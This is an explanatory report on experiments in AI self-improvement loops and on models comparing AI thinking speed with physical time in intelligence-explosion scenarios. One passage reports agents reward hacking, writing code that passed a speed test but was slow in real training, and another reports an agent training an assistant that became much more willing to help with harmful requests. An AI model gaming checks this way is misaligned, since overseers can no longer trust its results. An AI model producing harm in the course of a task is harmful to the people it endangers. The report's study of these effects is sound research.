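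### Results on unseen tasks

Because the loop selected agents by their private grades, Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. The table gives the average scores, with one standard error for the most important ones. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) |
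|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Built by people | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains extended beyond the tasks used to select it. Forecasting is only one task, but the result is especially interesting because the run had included nothing like it. Both evolved agents found nearly the same improvement every time, while the other two found something comparable at most once in three attempts.

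The final agent clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench and probably on forecasting, but the other two differences are about the size of the standard errors or smaller. On ALE-Bench, even the simple starting agent scored slightly higher than the human-built one, so two years of human work had produced no advantage there for the loop to overcome. Matching a strong production agent in eight days is still impressive, though that same human-built agent did the rewriting.

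Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The agents wrote low-level code that had to run fast in a separate test, and the team then measured whether it was still fast inside a real training program. Of 38 cases, the starting agent's code failed this check in 55%, the human-built agent's in 39%, and the final agent's in 32%. The final agent had only three fewer failures than the human-built agent.

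### Did the improved agent become a better improver?

We can't answer this from the main run, because the same human-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites. The improvements accumulated, but the improved agents did not help find later ones.

The pace of improvement wouldn't settle the question either. The gaps between accepted rewrites were 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, which shows no acceleration. But a better improver could still take longer to find the next change if the easy ones come first. A fair test gives the old and new improvers the same target and the same budget, then compares how much progress each makes.

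Srikanth and colleagues ran such a comparison, which they call the ignition test. They had the step-47 agent and the human-built agent each try to improve the step-47 agent over 50 steps, with three runs per improver. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Runs with the step-47 agent as improver got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

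The ignition test also left out the starting agent, so even a clear win over the human-built agent wouldn't have shown how much of the step-47 agent's skill at making improvements came from the earlier rewrites. Measuring that would require running the starting agent on the same target.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that self-improvement can help in this way. When its developers had the original agent do all the rewriting, the resulting agents were weaker than when improved agents took over. But the original agent was not a strong coder, so it had plenty of room to become a better improver. Weco's comparison started with a much stronger improver and found no clear gain.

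### When the updated agent runs the next round

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the agent can change both its scaffold and its weights, and the updated agent runs the next round. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, in a minimal scaffold, and gave each run up to ten three-hour rounds. For comparison, they had two stronger outside agents improve the same starting system without being updated themselves.

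In the clearest case of an improved system improving itself again, the goal was to use knowledge more accurately. The agent first rewrote its scaffold, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then took over the research, wrote 48 training examples and used them to train new weights, which raised accuracy to 88%.

| Improver | SimpleQA (%) | GPQA Diamond, science questions (%) | Hours used |
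|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 82.0 | 65.2 | |
| The system itself | 88.0 | 53.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.6 | 56.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 67.2 | 4.9 |

This still doesn't show that the system got better at improving itself. Both gains were three points, or about 15 questions out of 500, and came from a single run. The outside agents used different models and far less time, so comparing them with the self-improving system doesn't isolate the effect of updating the improver. The experiment lacks a run in which the original Qwen agent stays fixed and does all the improving.

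The 12-point fall on science questions also suggests a risk for longer loops. If a change helps with the current goal but damages an ability that research depends on, the next improver will be worse. RSI-Env measures performance separately and accepts any update that runs properly, so it would not automatically reject such a change.

*RSIGym* is a similar research environment. In tests by Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), the best agent closed an average of 48% of the remaining performance gap on five benchmarks. However, Qu and colleagues point out that the improved systems did not run the later rounds.

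### RSI Arena: training a different model

Much of the work of building an AI model is turning a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to ten agents, each using a different frontier model. All started from the same NVIDIA base model with about 30 billion weights. Each had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

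Huang and colleagues measured each result against NVIDIA's own assistant, which was built from the same base model. If the base model scored 20 on a test and NVIDIA's assistant scored 60, a new assistant that scored 50 would have closed 75% of the gap. They calculated this percentage for 12 benchmarks and took the median. All ten agents produced working assistants, with medians from 32% to 76%. GPT-6 Astra trained the best one. The comparison used NVIDIA's assistant with its ability to reason at length before answering turned off, which made it weaker.

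People also compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rated the Astra-trained assistant slightly lower than NVIDIA's, but the two were level after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

More computing time did not reliably produce better assistants. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its assistant to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. The agents mostly followed known recipes and spent much of their time on practical problems such as running out of memory.

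In a second stage, the agents had three more days to improve their assistants using people's votes. The best median rose from 76% to 87%, but the typical change was only two percentage points. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in the adjusted human ratings. Some of the lessons the agents drew were superficial. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The instructions had not mentioned safety, and another agent's assistant became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

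RSI Arena shows that agents can carry out an important part of model development. But as Huang and colleagues say, the agents did not improve themselves, because they trained a separate, smaller model, not their own. Catching up with an assistant that NVIDIA had already built is also easier than producing one that beats the best existing models.

### How far can a loop go if it changes only the scaffold?

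In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. He thinks a fixed model that keeps redesigning its scaffold might make some progress, but the gains would quickly run out unless the model also improved.

The AIDE² results mostly support him. Nearly all the improvement on unseen tasks came by step 47. The ALE-Bench score rose 177 points by then and another 77 by step 85, but the other three scores barely changed after step 47, and two of them fell slightly. The ignition test shows a similar pattern. Its two sets of runs started from the step-47 agent and finished with average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, while the original run, continuing from the same agent, finished at 0.778. The similar final grades may mean that this model was close to the best grade it could get on these tasks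 with this budget.

Although the gains levelled off, they were not small. With a budget of $20 per ALE-Bench run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while the stronger and more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. Part of that lead may come from the final scaffold avoiding the prompt overflows that cut short 48 runs in the starting scaffold at this budget. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5.

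*RSIAgent* (2026) also reports gains without changing the model's weights. Its partial-credit score on OSWorld, a test of using computer programs, rose from 72.0 to 79.0, more than six points above the score reported for GPT-6 Astra. On a second benchmark, where it already scored 83.8, it gained only 1.1 points. A scaffold can apparently make up for part of a model's weakness, but no experiment described here shows that the gains from scaffold changes continue indefinitely or grow from round to round.

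Ord's claim is about a fixed model. In RSI-Env's best case, the agent got its second gain by training new weights after improving its scaffold. A better model could also make new scaffolds worth trying, so the scaffold loop could start again with each new model. The scaffold loop could then contribute to a larger loop if the improved agents helped build the next model sooner or make it better.

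## How can an AI's subjective time be compared with physical time?

An AI can finish a research project sooner than a person by having better ideas or by working through the same ideas faster. The speed ratio is the number of years of human-equivalent thinking that one copy does in a physical year, so it measures only how fast an AI thinks. The ratio has a clear meaning for a simulated human brain, but not for a language model.

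### Simulated brains and language models

Suppose engineers scanned a human brain and wrote a program that simulated every neuron. Nobody can do this yet, but philosophers have discussed it for decades as whole brain emulation. The program would calculate the state of all the neurons in steps of a thousandth of a second, and these steps would add up to a simulated time separate from physical time. If the program simulated ten seconds of brain activity in each physical second, its speed ratio would be 10. Faster chips would raise the ratio without changing any of the simulation's thoughts.

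A language model produces one token after another, and no particular number of tokens corresponds to a second of human thought. Its abilities also differ from a person's, so it may write a page of code in less time than a person takes to read the question, but spend an hour failing at a task the person finds easy. To estimate the ratio of its speed to a person's, we have to pick a task that both can do and compare how fast they do it, and the result depends heavily on which task we pick.

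### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is an emulated brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

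These examples mostly multiply physical time by the speedup. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon contains 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without sleep. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the emulation watches fall for several hours. A cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, so about 75 minutes would be more accurate.

The million-fold figure comes from comparing neurons with electronic circuits. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from about 2011, treats a second of thought as about a thousand steps. A brain-like circuit that took one clock cycle per step and ran at a billion cycles a second would do a million seconds of thinking every second, or a year of thinking in about 30 seconds. The calculation assumes hardware built like a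 brain, which is very different from the chips that run today's language models.

Speed alone may not be enough for self-improvement. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) calculated that a human-level AI running 1,000 times as fast as a person could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But Hall observed that chimpanzees would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it. He suggested that a sped-up AI of average human intelligence might just get a lot of work done, while one as clever as a top scientist might improve itself exponentially. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) similarly distinguishes a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion.

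### Estimating the ratio from tokens per second

The easiest figure to find for a language model is how many tokens it generates per second. Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts human reading speed at 10 tokens per second, so a model that generates 50 tokens per second has a speed ratio of 5 relative to a human reader.

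But generating text is more like speaking or typing than reading. People speak at about 150 words a minute. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so they produce a little over three tokens per second, and the same model has a ratio of 15. A fast typist manages about one word per second, which makes the ratio nearly 40. By about 2025, large models typically ran at 50 to 300 tokens per second, and some specialised systems exceeded 1,000. At 300, the ratios would be 30 for reading, 90 for speaking and 225 for typing.

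All of these ratios are flawed because producing words isn't the same as thinking. A person may think silently for a minute before writing a sentence, while many models write out pages of working, including false starts, before they answer. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in 30 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes a minute, so its ratio for that problem is 0.5.

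More capable models may also be slower. Epoch AI found that the time per token rises with the square root of a model's size and falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A model 100 times as large would take about ten times as long per token on similar chips, and halving that time would require eight times the bandwidth. If an improvement loop makes its models more capable by making them larger, each model could think more slowly than the one before.

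### Estimating the ratio from the time per task

We can avoid counting words by giving a person and an AI the same task and timing both. METR does something similar when it tests agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to its 2026 tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and how the agent is set up. If "several" means about five, an agent takes about 24 minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours, a speed ratio of about 5.

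This method comes closest to measuring human-equivalent thinking, because it includes reading, planning and testing as well as writing. But it also counts efficiency as speed. An agent that solves a problem in half as many steps will finish in half the time, even if each step takes just as long. According to METR, agents finish sooner in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one attempt and need to look up less.

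METR's comparison also leaves out failures. Suppose an agent is five times as fast as a person but succeeds only half the time. If it can try again, it needs two attempts on average, so its effective speed ratio is 2.5. But trying again doesn't always help. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, where it did no useful human-equivalent work, however quickly it ran.

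The problem is worse for work that requires judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A speed ratio based on coding tasks therefore doesn't measure how fast an AI would do all the work of a research scientist.

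The human times are probably too long as well. METR's testers are skilled professionals, but they come to each task with little background. An engineer who already knew the project would finish sooner, and the agent's advantage would be smaller.

### Estimating the ratio from serial steps

Serial steps have to happen one after another, because each needs the result of the one before. A modern AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses, the connections between neurons, typically fire between one and 100 times a second. That suggests chips can perform serial steps at least 10 million times faster than brains.

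*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this comparison is misleading. A chip can't do a useful piece of a language model's work in one tick. The essay's calculation goes as follows:

1. The basic operation in a language model is to multiply two large tables of numbers. On an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, a multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
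2. A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to run in sequence, so one token takes at least 200 serial steps.
3. Those 200 steps take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens per second, or 10,000 serial steps per second.

A chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner, because each token in an answer depends on the earlier ones.

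*Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* says that the brain performs hundreds of serial steps per second. If we take a range of 200 to 1,000, the model's speed ratio is between 10 and 50. The A100 can finish a very small multiplication in about 4.5 microseconds, which would allow roughly 1,100 tokens per second and a ratio in the hundreds. However, most of the chip's capacity would sit idle, so each token would cost far more.

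A serial step in a brain is also very different from one in a chip, because billions of neurons can be active at once. The essay therefore compares total calculation. It estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and that a model uses 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> per token. At 50 tokens per second, a model does 0.5% to 5% as much calculation as a brain. The essay's conclusion that there is no meaningful sense in which current models think faster than people seems too strong, because a system that does less work at once can still reach the next step sooner. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain.

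### How far the estimates disagree

The table compares a person with a model that generates 50 tokens per second, except in the rows for tasks and conversation, which use separate measurements. The conversation figures come from *Ultra Instinct* (2025), which reports that voice models respond half a second to a second after someone stops speaking.

| What we compare | Person | AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
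| Generating text, against reading | 10 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second | 5 |
| Generating text, against speaking | 3.3 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second | 15 |
| Generating text, against fast typing | 1.3 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second | 38 |
| Completing a task | 2 hours | About 24 minutes, if "several" means five | 5 |
| Serial steps | 200 to 1,000 per second | 10,000 per second | 10 to 50 |
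| Reacting in conversation | 5 to 10 times per second | 1 to 2 times per second | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Total calculation | 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Clock ticks, against synapses firing | Up to 100 per second | 1 billion per second | At least 10 million |

The ratios for tokens and serial steps look similar, but they aren't independent evidence, because the number of serial steps per second is the number of tokens per second multiplied by 200. At 300 tokens per second, both ratios would be six times as high. The ratio for completed tasks would rise by less, because an agent spends some of its time waiting for programs to run.

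Time per task is the most useful of these measures for research because it includes everything needed to get a result. An agent can write dozens of times as fast as a person types but finish the task only a few times as fast. Time per task suggests that current agents are several times as fast as people on well-defined technical work they can already do, but it gives no ratio for work they can't do.

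### Faster minds and more minds

Running more copies of an AI increases the total amount of thinking but does not make any copy think faster. In one physical year, a lab would get 10,000 person-years of work from either 1,000 copies running at ten times human speed or 10,000 copies running at human speed. Ten years of subjective time would pass for each of the faster copies, but only one year for each of the slower ones.

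The difference between running an AI faster and running more copies of it matters when work has to happen in order. Suppose a project has 900 hours of work that can be divided among workers and 100 hours in which every step depends on the last. One person would need 1,000 hours. One AI at ten times human speed would need 100, while ten AIs at human speed would need 190. With 1,000 AIs at human speed, the project would still take about 101 hours, because adding copies can't shorten the 100 hours of serial work. Researchers working in parallel may also duplicate each other's efforts, which is why many models of research progress include a further penalty for adding researchers.

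*Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a simpler example. A person who works at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. The discussion suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can by doing each member's work in turn. A possible exception is a problem that benefits from the group's different knowledge and approaches, since a fast mind could try different approaches one after another only if it can think of them.

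Copies running at very high speeds would also find it hard to work together. A message can take about a quarter of a second to travel around the world over the internet. For a mind running a million times as fast as a person, that would be nearly three days of subjective time.

Much of the recent growth in AI labour has come from running more agents. A Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one workday, so 5.7 workdays is almost 46 hours, longer than any single agent could run in a day. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

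These figures don't measure how fast the agents think. If OpenAI doubled every agent's speed and ran the agents for the same number of hours, they could do more work, but the number of agent workdays would stay the same.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI would be expected to complete with 50% probability. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure an AI's speed, so o3 didn't necessarily work for 110 minutes or do 110 minutes' worth of thinking on such a task.

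To calculate a time horizon, METR times human experts on each task and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't include the AI's own working time.

Suppose two agents succeed on exactly the same tasks, but one takes five minutes on each and the other takes five hours. They have the same time horizon, although one is 60 times as fast. If a lab moves a model to chips twice as fast, its speed ratio may rise, but its time horizon should stay the same as long as it solves the same tasks. If a new model can solve harder tasks but thinks no faster, its time horizon rises while its speed stays the same. So when the time horizon doubles every few months, AI can do harder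 tasks, but the doubling doesn't measure how quickly subjective time passes for it.

A long time horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has done a lot of work. METR notes that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since many people or AI copies could solve them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that a person can understand only by knowing what they have already tried.

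Human time is an uneven measure even of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the AIs. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also warns against reading too much into time horizons of months or years, because its test tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others.

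### Thinking and felt duration

Subjective time, in the sense of thinking done, differs from how long something feels. An hour in a waiting room may feel longer to a person than an hour of absorbing work, even though they think more while working.

An AI can only have felt duration if it has experiences. Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any. Philosophers disagree about what experience requires:

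- Functionalists believe that experience depends on how a system's processes are organised, whatever the system is made of. David Chalmers, for example, argues that a person's experience would stay the same if chips with the same function gradually replaced their neurons. On this view, an emulated brain with a speed ratio of 10 would plausibly feel ten years pass in one physical year. A language model is organised very differently from a brain, so functionalists can still disagree about whether it feels anything.
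- John Searle argued that simulating a brain would not by itself produce experience, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. If he was right, a simulated brain on an ordinary computer would have no felt duration, however fast it ran.
- Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, says that experience depends on the physical structure of the machine and how its parts affect one another. The same program could then have experiences on one kind of hardware and none on another.

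These disagreements matter for the welfare of AI systems, but the argument about the pace of progress depends only on how much thinking those systems do. If a machine does ten years of research in one year, the results arrive just as soon whether or not it feels time pass.

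## Is faster progress in physical time also faster in the AI's subjective time?

How much an AI achieves in a calendar year depends on how much it achieves in each year of its own thinking, and on how many of those years fit into the calendar year:

progress per physical year = progress per subjective year × speed ratio

Suppose an AI thinks ten times as fast as a person and makes three advances per subjective year, or 30 per physical year. Its successor thinks 40 times as fast, but the remaining problems are harder, so it makes only one advance per subjective year, or 40 per physical year. Progress is then a third faster in physical time, even though each advance takes the AI three times as much subjective time.

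Progress can therefore get faster in physical time while getting slower in subjective time. The calendar pace rises whenever the speed ratio grows by a larger factor than the subjective pace falls. In the example, the speed ratio quadrupled and the subjective pace fell to a third.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself, but it helps explain past accelerations. People always have a speed ratio of 1, so progress is equally fast in their subjective time and in physical time. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Individual people didn't think any faster, so growth became 60 times as fast in their subjective time too, though there were also far more people thinking.

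### Doubling speed every two subjective years

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, computing speed rose at a similar rate. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AIs took over the research behind this trend. His argument runs:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
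2. Those are two years of work by researchers, who happen to be human.
3. If AIs as capable as those researchers do the work instead, speed doubles every two subjective years.
4. The AIs run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles how fast they think.

The AIs start at human speed, so the first doubling takes two physical years. They then think twice as fast and fit the next two subjective years of work into one physical year. The table continues the series.

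| Doubling | Speed ratio during the work | Subjective time | Physical time | Physical time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 2 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | 2 years | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 years | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |

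Each doubling takes half the time left before the four-year mark, so the total never passes four years, however many doublings there are. If the doublings never stopped, speed would go to infinity at the four-year mark. This is a mathematical singularity, a point in finite time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite.

The column of subjective times doesn't change, because speed doubles every two years for the AIs, as it did for the human engineers before them, so the explosion in physical time comes entirely from the speed ratio.

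The table's last rows are implausible if taken literally, because the 20th doubling would require someone to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. Two years later, in the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) presented the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He still thought the scenario was useful as a minimal case, because it included only gains in speed, not in intelligence.

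Yudkowsky claimed that a self-accelerating Moore's law could outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply that difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling premise needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky's claim follows only if designing the next generation of chips is exempt from this growth in difficulty.

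### Continuous improvement

In the four-year version, the AIs work at their old speed for a whole doubling and then get the entire speedup at once. If they could use each small improvement as soon as they found it, they would finish sooner. Let S be the speed ratio, t physical time and τ subjective time, with both times in years. Then:

1. Subjective time passes S times as fast as physical time, so dτ/dt = S.
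2. Speed doubles every two subjective years, so dS/dτ = kS, where k = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per year.
3. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of speed in physical time: dS/dt = kS².
4. If S starts at 1, the solution is S = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity when t = 1/k, or after about 2.9 years.

The third step has two factors of S because a faster AI gains more speed in each subjective year when growth is exponential. It also gets through more subjective years in each physical year, which gives the second factor.

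There is no singularity in subjective time, because the solution to the second step, S = 2<sup>τ/2</sup>, is ordinary exponential growth and stays finite after any finite number of subjective years. Infinitely many subjective years would pass for the AI before the 2.9-year mark in physical time, nearly all of them in the final moments. After 2.8 physical years, the AI would be thinking 34 times as fast as a person, but only about ten subjective years would have passed.

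The totals of 4 and 2.9 years differ only because of how long the AI waits for its upgrades. With continuous improvement, the first doubling takes 1.44 physical years instead of 2, because the AI speeds up while it works. Every later doubling is shortened by the same proportion. With one upgrade per subjective year, the total is about 3.4 years, and with ten upgrades per doubling it is 3.0. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives both versions for a doubling time of 18 months. His steps of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on total 36 months, while continuous improvement would take about 26.

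New chips arrive in generations, so the stepwise version describes them better. Improvements to software can be smaller and more frequent.

### When the rounds stop getting shorter

Equations that treat improvement as continuous can obscure how much a singularity depends on shrinking the generation time, the physical time that one round of the improvement loop takes. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any year, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. Ord shows that a singularity in a model with separate rounds requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox of a runner who must repeatedly cover half the remaining distance.

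Doubling the speed every generation is more than enough to keep the total physical time finite. Suppose each generation of machines takes two subjective years to design. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, the generations take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 physical years, and the sum grows without limit as the series continues. But if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, the times add up to about 3.3 years. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding that a quadratic speedup is enough while a linear one is not.

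If each generation takes a minimum amount of physical time, progress can hold a steady pace in physical time while slowing in subjective time. Suppose no round can take less than a month, because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. Yudkowsky's doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Speed would keep doubling every calendar month, but the AIs would experience a longer wait for each doubling. At 32 times human speed, a month contains 32 months of subjective time, and after the next doubling it contains 64.

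Ord expects a real explosion to change in a similar way. Growth would accelerate while AIs took over more of the research and shortened the rounds, become a fast exponential once the rounds couldn't get much shorter, and finally level off near some limit. He adds that a model with a singularity can still be useful if it fits part of the rise better than an exponential does. The date when the model predicts infinite growth is then a date by which something the model leaves out must have begun to limit growth.

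### Adding researchers instead of speeding them up

Writers often trace the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Ord presents the four-year series as Solomonoff's model. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, doesn't give that series. His equations describe a research community that grows:

- dc/dt = Rx. Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AIs, with the human community as 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and x is how much computing power a dollar buys.
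- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Adding an equal number of AIs would make the price halve every two years.

In Solomonoff's model, more AIs make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more AIs, and the community becomes infinite after a time that depends on the spending. That time is 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys AIs equal to the whole human community, about 11 years if it buys a tenth of that, and 21.5 years if it buys a hundredth.

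He thought the middle case was realistic. He projected that in 2025, machines equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million, so a budget of $10 million a year would reach the infinity point in about 11 years. He called infinity "a bit high" and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth. He noted that when an equation in science gives an infinity, the equation usually stops being valid before that point.

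Each machine in this model matches one person. If it also thinks at human speed, its speed ratio stays at 1, and the 11 physical years are also 11 subjective years. A researcher in that community would see progress accelerate just as people outside would. In Yudkowsky's version, a fixed group of researchers sees no acceleration, because every doubling takes them two subjective years.

Each doubling takes the same number of researcher-years in both models, if we count the thinking of all the AIs together. The work gets done sooner in Yudkowsky's model because the researchers think faster, and in Solomonoff's because there are more of them. So whether progress is faster in subjective time depends on whether we count the time of one copy or the thinking of the whole group.

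Recent hardware trends fit Solomonoff's version better. Yudkowsky (2013) notes that serial processor speed stopped growing at its regular rate in 2004, although transistor density kept rising. Since then, chips have improved mainly by doing more operations at once. That helps a lab run more copies of a model or larger models, but does much less to speed up one chain of thought.

### When each doubling takes more work

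In his series, Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Suppose instead that each doubling takes h times as much thought as the one before, with the number of copies fixed. Because the AIs also think twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes h/2 times as much physical time as the one before.

| h | Subjective years for the first four doublings | Physical years for the first four doublings | Physical years until the singularity |
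|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2, 0.5, 0.13, 0.03 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| 3 | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Never |

When h is between 1 and 2, progress speeds up in physical time but slows down in subjective time. At h = 1.5, each doubling would take less physical time than the last, with a singularity after eight years. But each would take the AIs 50% more subjective time than the one before, so they could reasonably say that their field was slowing down. The fourth doubling would take them almost seven subjective years.

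Progress accelerates in both physical and subjective time when h is below 1, and slows in both when h is above 2. At h = 0.5, speed would become infinite after four subjective years, so progress would be explosive even in the AIs' subjective time. At h = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and the pace in physical time stays constant.

When h is below 2, the time until the singularity is 2/(1 − h/2) years, which rises steeply as h approaches 2. It is 8 years for h = 1.5, 40 years for 1.9 and 400 years for 1.99. At 1.9, each doubling takes only 5% less physical time than the last, which would be hard to notice in the first few rounds. A small error in estimating h could therefore change the forecast from an explosion within a decade to what looks like steady progress for a generation.

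If we also include h in the continuous equation, speed grows at a rate proportional to S raised to the power 2 − log₂ h, where log₂ h is the power to which 2 must be raised to give h. When h is 1, the power is 2, as before. When h is 1.5, it is about 1.4, and when h is 2, it is 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Any power above 1 gives this equation a singularity.

The dividing line is 2 only because each round doubles the AIs' speed. If each round made them 20% faster, the calendar pace would rise only if h were below 1.2. If the rounds made the AIs more capable but no faster, the dividing line would be 1, and the physical and subjective trends would always go in the same direction.

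Progress can also speed up in subjective time while slowing down in physical time, because larger models tend to run more slowly. For example, if a new model needs half as much thinking as its predecessor to make the next advance but runs at a third of the speed, the advance takes one and a half times as long in physical time.

Yudkowsky (2013) recalls what was in effect a disagreement with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about h. In 2001, he asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a cheap computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it. This would make h equal to 2, though Yudkowsky stresses that Kurzweil was answering on the spot.

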